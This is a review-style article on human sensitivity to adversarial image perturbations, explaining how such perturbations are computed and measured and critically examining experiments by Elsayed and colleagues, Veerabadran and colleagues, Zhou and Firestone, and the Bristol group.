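# Human sensitivity to adversarial image perturbations

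## Adversarial images and how people are tested on them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, computed to alter how a neural network classifies the image. The change can be so small that a person sees nothing wrong with the picture, yet the network switches from the right answer to an absurd one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They made AlexNet, a well-known network, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. For some years, most researchers assumed that people were immune. Since 2018, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested that assumption by showing people such images under conditions designed to reveal even a weak influence. The results are evidence of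 how far people and networks rely on the same image features. This matters to neuroscientists because many of them use these networks as models of the primate visual system.

### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one score per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving positive values that add up to 1. The output for an image x is thus a probability P(y | x) for every class y. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, distinguish 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. Few participants could identify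 a Chesapeake Bay retriever, so experimenters usually group the fine classes into coarse ones such as "dog" and "cat".

Training adjusts the network's weights and leaves the images alone. An attack does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For each of the 150,528 values, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's output would change if that value rose slightly. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

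minimize −log P(target | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and ε, the pixel budget, is the largest size the attacker permits. The quantity −log P is about 4.6 when the target's probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so reducing it makes the target class more probable. The altered image must also have valid pixel values, a condition included explicitly in the problem as formulated in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

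Gradient descent finds an approximate solution. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made images for their participants with a program that computes the gradient, moves every pixel value one small step in the direction that favours the target, resets any value more than ε from the original, and repeats. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already shown in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single step is often enough. They attributed this to many tiny changes, all pushing the same way, adding up to a large one.

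The panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has become the standard illustration of an adversarial image. The network GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers took the sign of the gradient at every pixel value and added the resulting pattern to the photograph, changing each value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both images and finds no meaningful structure in the pattern, even when it is magnified.

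Unlike a perturbed photograph, a fooling image shows people no recognisable object, yet a network confidently labels it as one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated images at random and kept the one with the highest confidence so far for each class. When each pixel mutated separately, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations their median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. A second method built images from simple mathematical functions, which favours symmetry and repetition, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

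These regular patterns often contain some features of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Nguyen and colleagues remark that viewers who already know the label can often begin to see where it came from, though nobody would have suggested it unprompted. Fooling images therefore test people differently from perturbed photographs, because they have no obvious correct answer to compete with the faint resemblance.

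### Pixel budgets

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in two main ways, which give very different numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value, here on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 2 lets every value change by up to two levels in either direction, and is written as 2/255 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, here with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image.

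One inequality connects them. If an image has D values and none changes by more than ε, the sum of squares is at most D × ε², so the ℓ2 norm is at most √D × ε. For a 224 × 224 colour image √D is about 388. An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 therefore permits an ℓ2 norm of at most 388 × 2/255, or about 3.0. Larger images have more values to change, and the ceiling rises with them:

| ℓ∞ limit | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image | 256 × 256 image | 384 × 384 image |
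|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 24 | 28 | 42 |
| 32/255 | 7.0 | 49 | 56 | 83 |

A perturbation reaches the ceiling only if every value changes by the full amount, so real ones fall somewhat below it. The conversion works only from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, because an ℓ2 size of 3 could come from changing every value by two levels or from turning three pixels from black to white. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, for images of 224 × 224 pixels. They treat anything up to 30 as a small perturbation, because random changes of that size leave people's recognition of objects intact. Spread evenly, 30 comes to about 20 levels per value, ten times the ℓ∞ limit of 2 in the table's first row, although both are called "small" in the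 literature.

Neither norm measures visibility. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, made pairs of perturbations with the same norm, one designed to preserve the visible structure of a photograph and one designed to damage it. Different groups of people then sorted the resulting 32 × 32 pixel images into ten categories. At an ℓ2 distance of 6, people correctly named 89% of the structure-preserving images and 57% of the damaged ones, compared with 93% of untouched photographs. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, or about 25 levels, the scores were 79% and 36%, compared with 91%. Conversely, slightly shifting or rotating a picture produces a very large norm but hardly any visible difference. Readers therefore cannot tell from the perturbation budget alone what participants saw. The result does not show that ordinary attacks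 of this size mislead people, because the damaging perturbations were designed to do so.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one alternative, a distance called LPIPS, which compares the activity two images cause inside a neural network and weights the differences to fit people's judgements of similarity. Most experiments on people still state their perturbation budgets in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and comparisons between these experiments have to account for the norm, the resolution and the kind of perturbation.

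### Transfer and adversarial training

The attacks described so far are called white-box attacks because the attacker needs the network's internal parameters to compute the gradient. A black-box attack doesn't require those parameters. It commonly relies on transfer, in which a perturbation computed from one system also affects another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among small classifiers of handwritten digits. Perturbations computed from one linear classifier made a network with two hidden layers misclassify 48.1% of the digits, compared with 5% for random noise about twice as large. Attackers can make transfer more likely by computing one perturbation against several networks at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

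Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, because nobody has the parameters of a human visual system or any way to compute its gradient. Experimenters have computed every perturbation shown to people from something else, usually a network, in the hope that it would transfer. Comparing people with the network under attack is therefore unfair, and it is better to compare them with a second network that wasn't used to compute the perturbation. When a perturbed image doesn't affect people, human vision may be robust, or the attacked network may have been a poor guide to the weak points of human vision, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

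The choice of guide matters, and the main alternative to a standard network is an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training replaces the usual goal, a low average error on the training images, with a low average error on the worst perturbed version of each:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a measure of error. In practice the program attacks the current network at each step of training, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. An early form of this cut a network's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, as Goodfellow and colleagues reported.

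Adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard network classified 91.67% of the clean images correctly, but none under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 74.39% of the clean images correctly and 28.40% under the same attack. Adversarially trained networks are commonly called "robust", but the term is relative, since small perturbations within that limit still changed most of this network's correct answers.

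### What participants do

People asked to name the object in a perturbed photograph of a panda will still say "panda", so naming tasks cannot detect an influence too weak to change the answer. Experimenters therefore use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers, and compare the results with chance, the score that random answering would give. Chance is 50% with two options and about 11% with nine. Perceptual bias is the shift from chance toward the class that the perturbation targets.

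Detecting a small bias takes many trials. If people choose the targeted class 53% of the time, 100 independent trials are too few to distinguish that from chance, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 trials, the standard error falls to half a point and the bias is clear. Inattention makes a bias harder to detect, because participants who answer without looking move the average toward chance. Veerabadran and colleagues discarded people who failed trials with an obvious answer. Gaziv and colleagues estimated each participant's rate of random answering from trials that showed a blue circle or triangle, and corrected the scores for it.

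The answer options limit what a forced-choice test can show. Suppose a photograph of a cat is perturbed toward "dog" and the options are "cat" and "dog". More errors might mean that the picture looks more like a dog, or only that it looks less like a cat. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, addressed this ambiguity by also using images for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed toward "dog". A general loss of image quality should not make people choose "dog" over "cat" for such an image. In another design, people see two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and choose which looks more like a cat, so the original object favours neither version.

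Researchers can also limit how long people see an image. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, followed by ten masks, which were high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. The masks interrupt visual processing that would otherwise continue after the photograph disappears. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a perturbation could cause more errors or change which ones they make. Brief exposure also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, which researchers believe makes the brain more like a network in which signals run only forward. However, results from briefly shown images may not hold for normal viewing.

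Any clutter laid over a photograph might raise the error rate, so for comparison experimenters flip the perturbation top to bottom before adding it to the unflipped photograph. The flipped pattern has the same pixel changes and norms, but it no longer lines up with the picture. In tests by Elsayed and colleagues, the aligned perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to compute them, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' predictions. If people also make more errors with the aligned version, clutter alone cannot explain the difference.

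Flipping the perturbation is a good but imperfect control, because an aligned perturbation might cover the edges that separate a cat from a dog, which a flipped one would miss. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to the flashed-image design. In a later experiment they flipped perturbations left to right, which is a stricter comparison because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom. Even then, two patterns with identical statistics can differ in how noticeable they are on a picture. The aligned images did look more distorted, and a separate experiment was needed to show that people were not choosing on that basis.

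### Noticing, being swayed and guessing

Discussions of adversarial images often conflate three questions: whether a person notices the perturbation, whether it biases their judgement of what the image shows, and whether they can guess which label the network gave. Any combination of yes and no answers is possible.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends heavily on the limit set on its size. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, one at a time, and asked whether each had been perturbed. People did poorly at ℓ∞ limits of 1/255 and 2/255, spotted most of the altered images at 4/255, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255. In a more sensitive task, people see two images together and say whether they are identical. Even then, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports 51% accuracy, where chance is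 50%, for very small perturbations that targeted recording sites in inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognizing objects.

Whether a perturbation biases people's choices is separate from whether they can see it. Someone can see coarse static all over a photograph and still be sure it shows a cat, while someone who reports nothing odd may choose "dog" slightly more often over hundreds of trials. Elsayed and colleagues found such a bias with flashed photographs, using perturbations of 32 levels that were clearly visible. They stress that the definition of an adversarial image does not require the perturbation to be invisible. If it did, nobody could make one for humans, because any change that alters what a person perceives is necessarily perceptible.

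Another kind of task asks participants to guess the network's label, which is a question about the machine. A participant who looks at red stitches on white and has to choose between "baseball" and an unrelated label can work out the answer without seeing a baseball in the pattern. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies that used conspicuous images, arguing that an observer could make an educated guess about how another observer would respond. Success at guessing does show that the pattern contains something people can connect with the label. Testing whether the pattern changed what they saw requires a task that asks only about the picture.

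## Perturbed photographs flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, ran the first direct test of whether perturbations that fool networks also influence people. Earlier results had hinted that they might. A perturbation computed against one network usually looks like meaningless texture, but perturbations made to work from many angles had sometimes resembled their target. A picture of a cat, altered so that a network would classify it as a computer, had developed computer-like features, and a patch designed to make networks detect a toaster looked something like a toaster. If making a perturbation fool many networks also gives it features that people recognise, it might affect people too.

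### Perturbations designed to transfer to people

The team attacked ten convolutional networks at once. These networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, came from six related designs. For each photograph, the program averaged the networks' scores for the target class and followed the gradient of that average, moving pixel values two levels per step and never more than 32 levels from the original. It then enlarged any perturbation that fell short of the limit, so that all of them had the same ℓ∞ norm. The team discarded every image that did not fool all ten networks, so participants saw the photographs on which the attack had worked best. This selection is sensible for detecting an effect but poor for estimating its size on an average picture.

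The researchers chose a generous limit of 32 levels to make transfer as likely as possible, while keeping the change small enough that someone with time to look would still name the original object. They also compressed each photograph's pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the perturbation at both ends, so a change of 32 levels is about 18% of the remaining contrast range. Veerabadran and colleagues give the image size as 256 × 256 pixels. At that size, the limit permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 56, well above what Gaziv and colleagues count as small, even allowing for the larger image.

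The most unusual component was a "retinal layer" placed in front of every network. Human vision is sharp only in roughly the central five degrees of the visual field and becomes steadily coarser further out, whereas a network receives the whole image at full resolution. An attack on an ordinary network might rely heavily on fine detail near the edge of the picture, and it would then fail on people simply because they could not see that detail while looking at the centre.

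The layer removes such detail before the network receives the image. For each point in the picture, the program computes the angle between that point and the centre of gaze, assuming the viewer is 61 centimetres from the screen. It then uses measurements from macaque monkeys to estimate the finest detail the eye can resolve at that angle. It blends several copies of the image, each blurred to a different degree, so that every point gets the right amount of blur. The picture was 15 centimetres wide and spanned 14.2 degrees, so its edges lay about 7 degrees from the centre and its corners about 10. Because the blurring is a smooth operation, the gradient passes through it, and the attack automatically produces changes that tend to survive the blur.

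It is unclear how much the retinal layer or the use of ten networks contributed. Elsayed and colleagues' only evidence is one picture of a cat perturbed toward "dog", which looked less like a dog when they removed the layer or attacked fewer networks. They did not test either change on participants. Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong benefit from the layer and called it inessential, but their participants could look freely around each image and see any part of it sharply. The layer may still have helped with flashed images, where there was no time to look around.

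### The task and its four conditions

The experiment used six familiar classes in three pairs: cats and dogs ("pets"), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). The team removed photographs whose overall colour or brightness revealed the class. Pictures with large green lawns, for example, almost always showed dogs.

Each session covered one pair. The participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second to a second before the photograph and its masks appeared. In some sessions the exposure was 71 milliseconds instead of 63. The participant then had a little over two seconds after the masks to name the object by pressing one of two buttons. Thirty-eight people took part, many of them in more than one pair, and each completed between 140 and 950 trials. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people might have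 confused the buttons, since the assignment of classes to buttons varied between sessions. The published version reports labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Such confusion would also have affected all conditions alike.

Photographs appeared in one of four conditions. In the "image" condition, people saw the unperturbed photograph, which shows how many mistakes the short exposure causes by itself. In the "adv" condition, the photograph was perturbed toward the other class in the pair, such as a cat toward "dog".

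The "flip" condition uses the same perturbation upside down to control for the visual clutter it adds. Even if participants made more errors with the upright perturbation, that would not show whether the perturbed cat looks more like a dog or only less like a cat.

The "false" condition, in which neither answer is right, separates these explanations. It used photographs from other ImageNet classes, such as the airplane perturbed toward "dog". Half of these images were perturbed toward one class and half toward the other, which cancels any general preference between the answers. Suppose people call 70% of airplanes "dog" regardless of the perturbation. They will match the target on 70% of the images perturbed toward "dog" and 30% of those perturbed toward "cat", for an average of 50%. A rate above 50% means the direction of the perturbation influenced the choice.

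Images in this condition qualified if they fooled at least seven of the ten networks. The perturbation was larger, at 40 levels, and people could see it. A participant might therefore have recognised the airplane, noticed something like fur in the added texture, and pressed "dog" because they had to give an answer. The condition shows that people can pick up information about the target from the perturbation in a fraction of a second, but not that anyone mistook an airplane for a dog.

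### Results by class pair

In the "false" condition, people chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues chart the rates and their statistical significance but do not give the rates as numbers. This is unfortunate because the case for steering depends mainly on this result, and a rate of 52% would mean something quite different from a rate of 70%.

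When the right answer was available, most participants did worse on adversarial images than on clean or flipped ones. The table compares their results with those of two "held-out" networks, which were not used to compute the perturbations. For the networks, an attack succeeded if the answer switched to the targeted class.

| | Pets | Hazard | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 24 | 32 |
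| Less accurate on adversarial than clean images | 29 (83%) | 19 (79%) | 21 (66%) |
| Less accurate on adversarial than flipped images | 22 (63%) | 16 (67%) | 23 (72%) |
| p-value, adversarial against flipped, all trials | < 0.001 | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Strength of bias in the "false" condition | middle | strongest | weakest |
| Attack success, standard ResNet V2 50 | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| Attack success, adversarially trained Inception V3 | 89% | 87% | 74% |

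The comparison with clean images is less informative because it includes the effect of clutter. Against flipped images, the majorities are smaller for pets and hazard, which suggests that clutter caused part of the harm there. If each person were equally likely to do worse on either kind of image, a majority at least as large as the 22 of 35 for pets would arise about 9% of the time. The figures for hazard and vegetables are about 8% and 1%. The tests across all trials give stronger results for pets and vegetables because they use thousands of answers and account for how much worse people did, but they may give more weight to the people who completed the most trials. Overall, 61 of the 91 comparisons went in the predicted direction, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though some people appear in more than one pair.

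The two measures of human sensitivity rank the class pairs differently. Spiders and snakes showed the strongest bias in the "false" condition but the weakest statistical difference between adversarial and flipped images. Broccoli and cabbage showed the reverse. The smaller number of participants in the hazard sessions may explain some of this. The measures may also reflect partly different effects, one mainly steering and the other mainly loss of detail. The network results match the "false" condition better, at least in that the attack was least successful on vegetables in both.

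The effect was much weaker in people than in the held-out networks. On pictures of pets, the standard network's accuracy was 99% on clean images, 93% on flipped ones and 8.7% on adversarial ones. The adversarially trained network was fooled slightly more often, so its training gave no visible protection. People's error rates on adversarial and flipped images differed by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points, according to Veerabadran and colleagues. In the slides for their talk *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that even hurried people are much more robust than networks.

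In the "false" condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes and slowest for vegetables, so a stronger bias went with a quicker answer. The team reports a correlation of −1 between the two, based on only three averages. Within the pairs, people also showed a significant bias toward the target when they answered quickly, but no detectable bias when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues take this to mean that people were more confident when the perturbation worked. The pattern would also arise if slow answers were mostly guesses by people who had missed the picture.

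When the right answer was available, the trend reversed and people were slower on adversarial images than on clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons reached significance. The team suggests that competing features of the true and target classes made people less sure. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results, and it allows both faster and slower answers to count as evidence that the perturbation had transferred. The response times are better used as the basis for a hypothesis in later work than as independent support.

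### Steering or hidden detail

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included all seven researchers behind the 2018 paper, returned to this experiment in 2023 and were more cautious about it. Their article describes it as Experiment 1 and acknowledges that it first appeared in 2018, so the figures come from a new analysis of old data, not a replication. They report a standardised effect size of 0.66, which means that the adversarial and flipped error rates differed by about two thirds of the typical spread between scores. The statistical test appears to count each person's score on each class pair as a separate observation, giving 91 observations from only 38 people. The researchers also disclose that the participants came from their own institute, though not from projects involving the research team. It is unknown whether such a group was more sensitive to digital artefacts than the general public.

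The 2023 article raises three objections to the experiment. The perturbations were larger than those in most work on networks, and the two-button task could not show that people were moving toward the target. An aligned perturbation may also hide identifying details that a flipped one leaves visible. An ear or a muzzle takes up a small area, and a pattern computed from a network that relies on ears and muzzles will concentrate there. If the same pattern is turned upside down, it may cover the background instead.

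Some direct evidence suggests that perturbations mislead people partly by hiding detail. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people recruited online and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped ones, a gap of 4.6 points, which is within the range found with flashed images. Looking for longer does not restore an ear that the perturbation has covered, so the researchers accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect. It need not explain all of the gap, since a perturbation that makes a cat look slightly more like a dog might still mislead people who look for longer. An error rate of 8.9% on an easy task with unlimited time suggests that some participants were careless or that the pictures were badly degraded. However, careless answering would raise both error rates and shrink the gap between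 them.

The "false" condition is the best reply to the objection, and the main text of the 2023 article does not discuss it. If the perturbation could only remove information, it is difficult to see how the same photograph could attract more "dog" answers when perturbed toward "dog" and more "cat" answers when perturbed toward "cat". The reply is not quite conclusive, because the photographs came from randomly chosen classes, and some, such as a picture of a fox, contain features of both animals. A perturbation toward "dog" could then work by hiding the catlike features. But that can hardly apply to most of ImageNet, which includes many vehicles, tools and pieces of furniture with no such features to hide.

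Another reviewer of the work by Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the result reflected the choice of pairs, because a cat and a dog look alike when shown very briefly. Similarity alone cannot explain the findings, since a cat looks as much like a dog in the clean and flipped conditions as in the adversarial one, but it does limit how far they generalise. When the right answer was available, the perturbation only had to move people between two similar classes, and the experiment does not show whether it could make them mistake a spider for a cabbage.

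The team's inspection of the images suggests that both mechanisms contributed. They noticed that some perturbations broke up the edges of objects, which removes information. Others strengthened edges, altered textures or exploited dark areas where a small change is easier to see. They ran no controlled experiment to find out which of these mattered. Even if the perturbations only hid detail, the result would be of some interest for comparing people and networks, because it would imply that the networks' gradients point to parts of the picture that people also need. This is weaker agreement than steering, in which people and networks also associate the same added pattern with the same class.

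### What happens when people take their time

Elsayed and colleagues state that their perturbations generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Their evidence was thin. Apart from inviting readers to look at the pictures themselves, they reported results for one photograph, a spider perturbed toward "snake". Four of the six participants who saw the perturbed photograph briefly called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the clean version. None of the 13 people who viewed the perturbed photograph at leisure called it a snake. Those 13 people were surveyed by email after the experiment, according to an earlier version of the paper.

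The difference between brief and long viewing of the spider is probably real, but the comparison changed several conditions at once. The people who answered by email had no masks to interrupt them, could move their eyes around the picture, and presumably used their own screens at whatever distance suited them. Any of these could have helped. One conference reviewer asked for an experiment that varied the exposure time and measured performance at each duration, but the published paper does not include it.

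If the effect does fade with time, Elsayed and colleagues see two possible reasons. People may be fundamentally more robust than networks once feedback within the visual system has had time to act, in which case engineers could try to copy that mechanism. Alternatively, people given more time may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different perturbations. They would then seem robust largely because attacks designed on networks without feedback would not produce those perturbations.

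In the untimed control of 2023, participants still made more errors on adversarial images than on flipped ones. The original claim is best read to mean that most people, given time, will name most of the pictures correctly. This could be true even if the perturbations still had some influence, and a survey about one spider could not have detected a shift of a few percentage points.

Early publicity obscured the importance of the time limit. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) opened the first version of their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, with a picture of a cat that, after perturbation, looks strikingly like a dog however long one views it. They noted in the caption that most of the images worked only when shown briefly. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) led with the same picture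 as an example of photographs that fool both humans and machines. Later versions of the paper added "Time-Limited" to the title and moved the cat to the supplementary material, where Elsayed and colleagues explain that they picked it because it already resembled a dog and that no participant in the experiment saw it.

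## Guessing the label a network gave an image

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled a neural network and asked them to guess the network's label. The flashed-photograph experiment had asked participants only to name what they saw. People guessed the network's label better than chance in all eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and the two concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed.

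In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) of the University of Bristol reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments and came close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that the agreement is weak, varies greatly from image to image, and depends on which images and labels the experimenter chooses. The two groups hardly dispute each other's numbers, but they disagree about how to measure agreement and what it implies.

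### Thinking like a machine

Nguyen and colleagues had called some of their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing any humans. In response, Zhou and Firestone recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told participants about "a machine that can look at a picture and tell us what it ...", which sometimes "gives surprising answers", and explained that it had done so for the pictures in the experiment. Participants had to guess the machine's answer for each image, which stayed on the screen until they responded.

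Altogether 1,800 people took part, 400 in the last experiment and 200 in each of the others. Zhou and Firestone excluded 205 who did not finish or whose typical answer took less than a second, but they report that the results do not depend on these exclusions.

They regard their test as harder to pass than the one with flashed photographs, because Elsayed and colleagues had built features of the eye into their attack, whereas these images came from attacks designed only to fool machines. But the test was much easier in another way, because participants knew that the machine's answer was odd and had time to look for what might have caused it.

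### Eight experiments on five sets of images

Four of the experiments used the same 48 fooling images, all regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the simplest version, people chose between AlexNet's label for the image and a label drawn at random from the other 47, and they picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. But a random alternative is often easy to reject. Someone looking at a round golden blob may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" only because bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second version in which the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In that version, people picked AlexNet's first choice 62% of the time.

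In the third version, all 48 labels were on the screen at once, and people matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for random guessing. The fourth version kept the 48 labels but did not mention the machine in the instructions. Participants saw the question "What is this?" and chose the label they would give if they had to pick one. Their average match rate with AlexNet hardly changed.

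Another experiment used eight images that looked like television static. On each trial, participants saw all eight with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that best fitted the label.

The remaining three experiments used images of recognisable things. One used 100 handwritten digits with perturbations that made LeNet, a small digit-reading network, misread them. Participants guessed the machine's label for each image, and the original digit did not count as an option. Another used 22 photographs altered by an attack called LaVAN, which confines the perturbation to a small patch, here in the bottom right corner. The attack can make a network label a daisy "jaguar" by changing 2% of the pixels. The last experiment used 106 computer-rendered objects with surface textures that mislead a network from several angles, such as an orange that it labels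 "power drill". Participants saw three views of each object.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
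| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static, choose one of eight images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Perturbed digits, nine options | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5% |
| Photographs with a patch, two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Mean agreement is the average share of images on which a participant picked the network's label. Zhou and Firestone reported it only for the first experiment, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the rest from the public data. The last column is derived from the two before it and allows a rough comparison between tasks with different numbers of options.

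The LaVAN patches gave some of the strongest agreement, but the researchers who devised them had already noticed that the altered pixels sometimes resemble a miniature of the target class. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* shows two examples, a fish and a milk jug, that are easy to make out in the corner of the picture. A person who matches such a patch to its label is recognising a small picture, and the network is presumably doing the same.

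Agreement with the network was weakest for the digits. According to the same blog post, participants answered "8" for a large share of them, whatever the network had answered. This suggests that many people had a favourite guess and paid little attention to the particular perturbation. The habit alone would not raise average agreement above chance if the network's answers were spread evenly over the digits, because a person who always answered "8" would then match about one in nine.

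In the static experiment, participants improved with practice, and a line fitted to their scores rises from 23% on the first trial to 35% on the eighth. Zhou and Firestone see this as a sign that people can learn to decipher such images. The blog post offers another explanation, which is that participants who had already matched one image to "robin" could rule it out when the next label appeared. Participants couldn't rule anything out this way on the first trial, so 23%, still nearly twice the chance level, is the safer estimate of how accurately they could match labels to static by sight.

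### Counting people or counting matches

With 48 labels, 88% of participants were above chance, even though the average participant disagreed with AlexNet on nine images out of ten (second and fourth columns of the table). These figures are compatible because chance in this task is only one match in 48. Anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one.

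To show how little this measure demands, Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do. If someone picks one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 images, the probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48 − k),

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images match. The formula gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one. The remaining 26.4% of blindfolded participants would have two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. A group that saw nothing at all would therefore appear in the second column as 45%.

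The measure also stops distinguishing between groups once agreement is even slightly above chance. By the same formula, people who matched the network on 5% of the images would score 81%, and people who matched it on 10% would score 98%. Any stronger agreement would score between 98% and 100%. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on half of the images.

This kind of figure is easy to misunderstand. European Scientist, in *Humans can think like computers*, reported that 91% of participants "agreed with the machine's first choice" over its second, but that is the share who did so more often than not. The average rate of agreement was 62%. Zhou and Firestone's phrase "surprisingly universal agreement" added to the confusion.

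Firestone defended the measure as a reviewer of the Bristol manuscript, in an exchange that eLife published alongside *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. He compared the problem to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. One could report the average weight loss or how many dieters lost any weight. If 95% of them lost some, the claim is false, even if nobody lost much. An average could mislead, because a few people's large losses could hide the fact that most people gained weight. He also remarked that 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% that most readers would assume.

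This is a good defence of the measure for refuting the claim that the images are "totally unrecognizable", but it is less clear that anybody had claimed that much. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had only said it was possible to produce such images, which remains true if some of the images are decipherable. Nguyen nevertheless told Zhou and Firestone in private that the phrase might have been an overstatement. The size of the agreement matters for the wider question of how far people and networks rely on the same features, and only the mean measures it.

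A third method counts the participants who scored above chance by a statistically significant margin. The blog post did this and got much lower figures, including 47% for the 48 labels, 15% for the digits and 8% for the static. These figures are easy to misread in the opposite direction. A participant in the static experiment gave only eight answers and needed five matches to pass the blog post's test. About one random guesser in 800 would pass, compared with the one participant in twelve who did. Firestone raised the same objection to a similar analysis in the Bristol group's draft, and the group removed the analysis.

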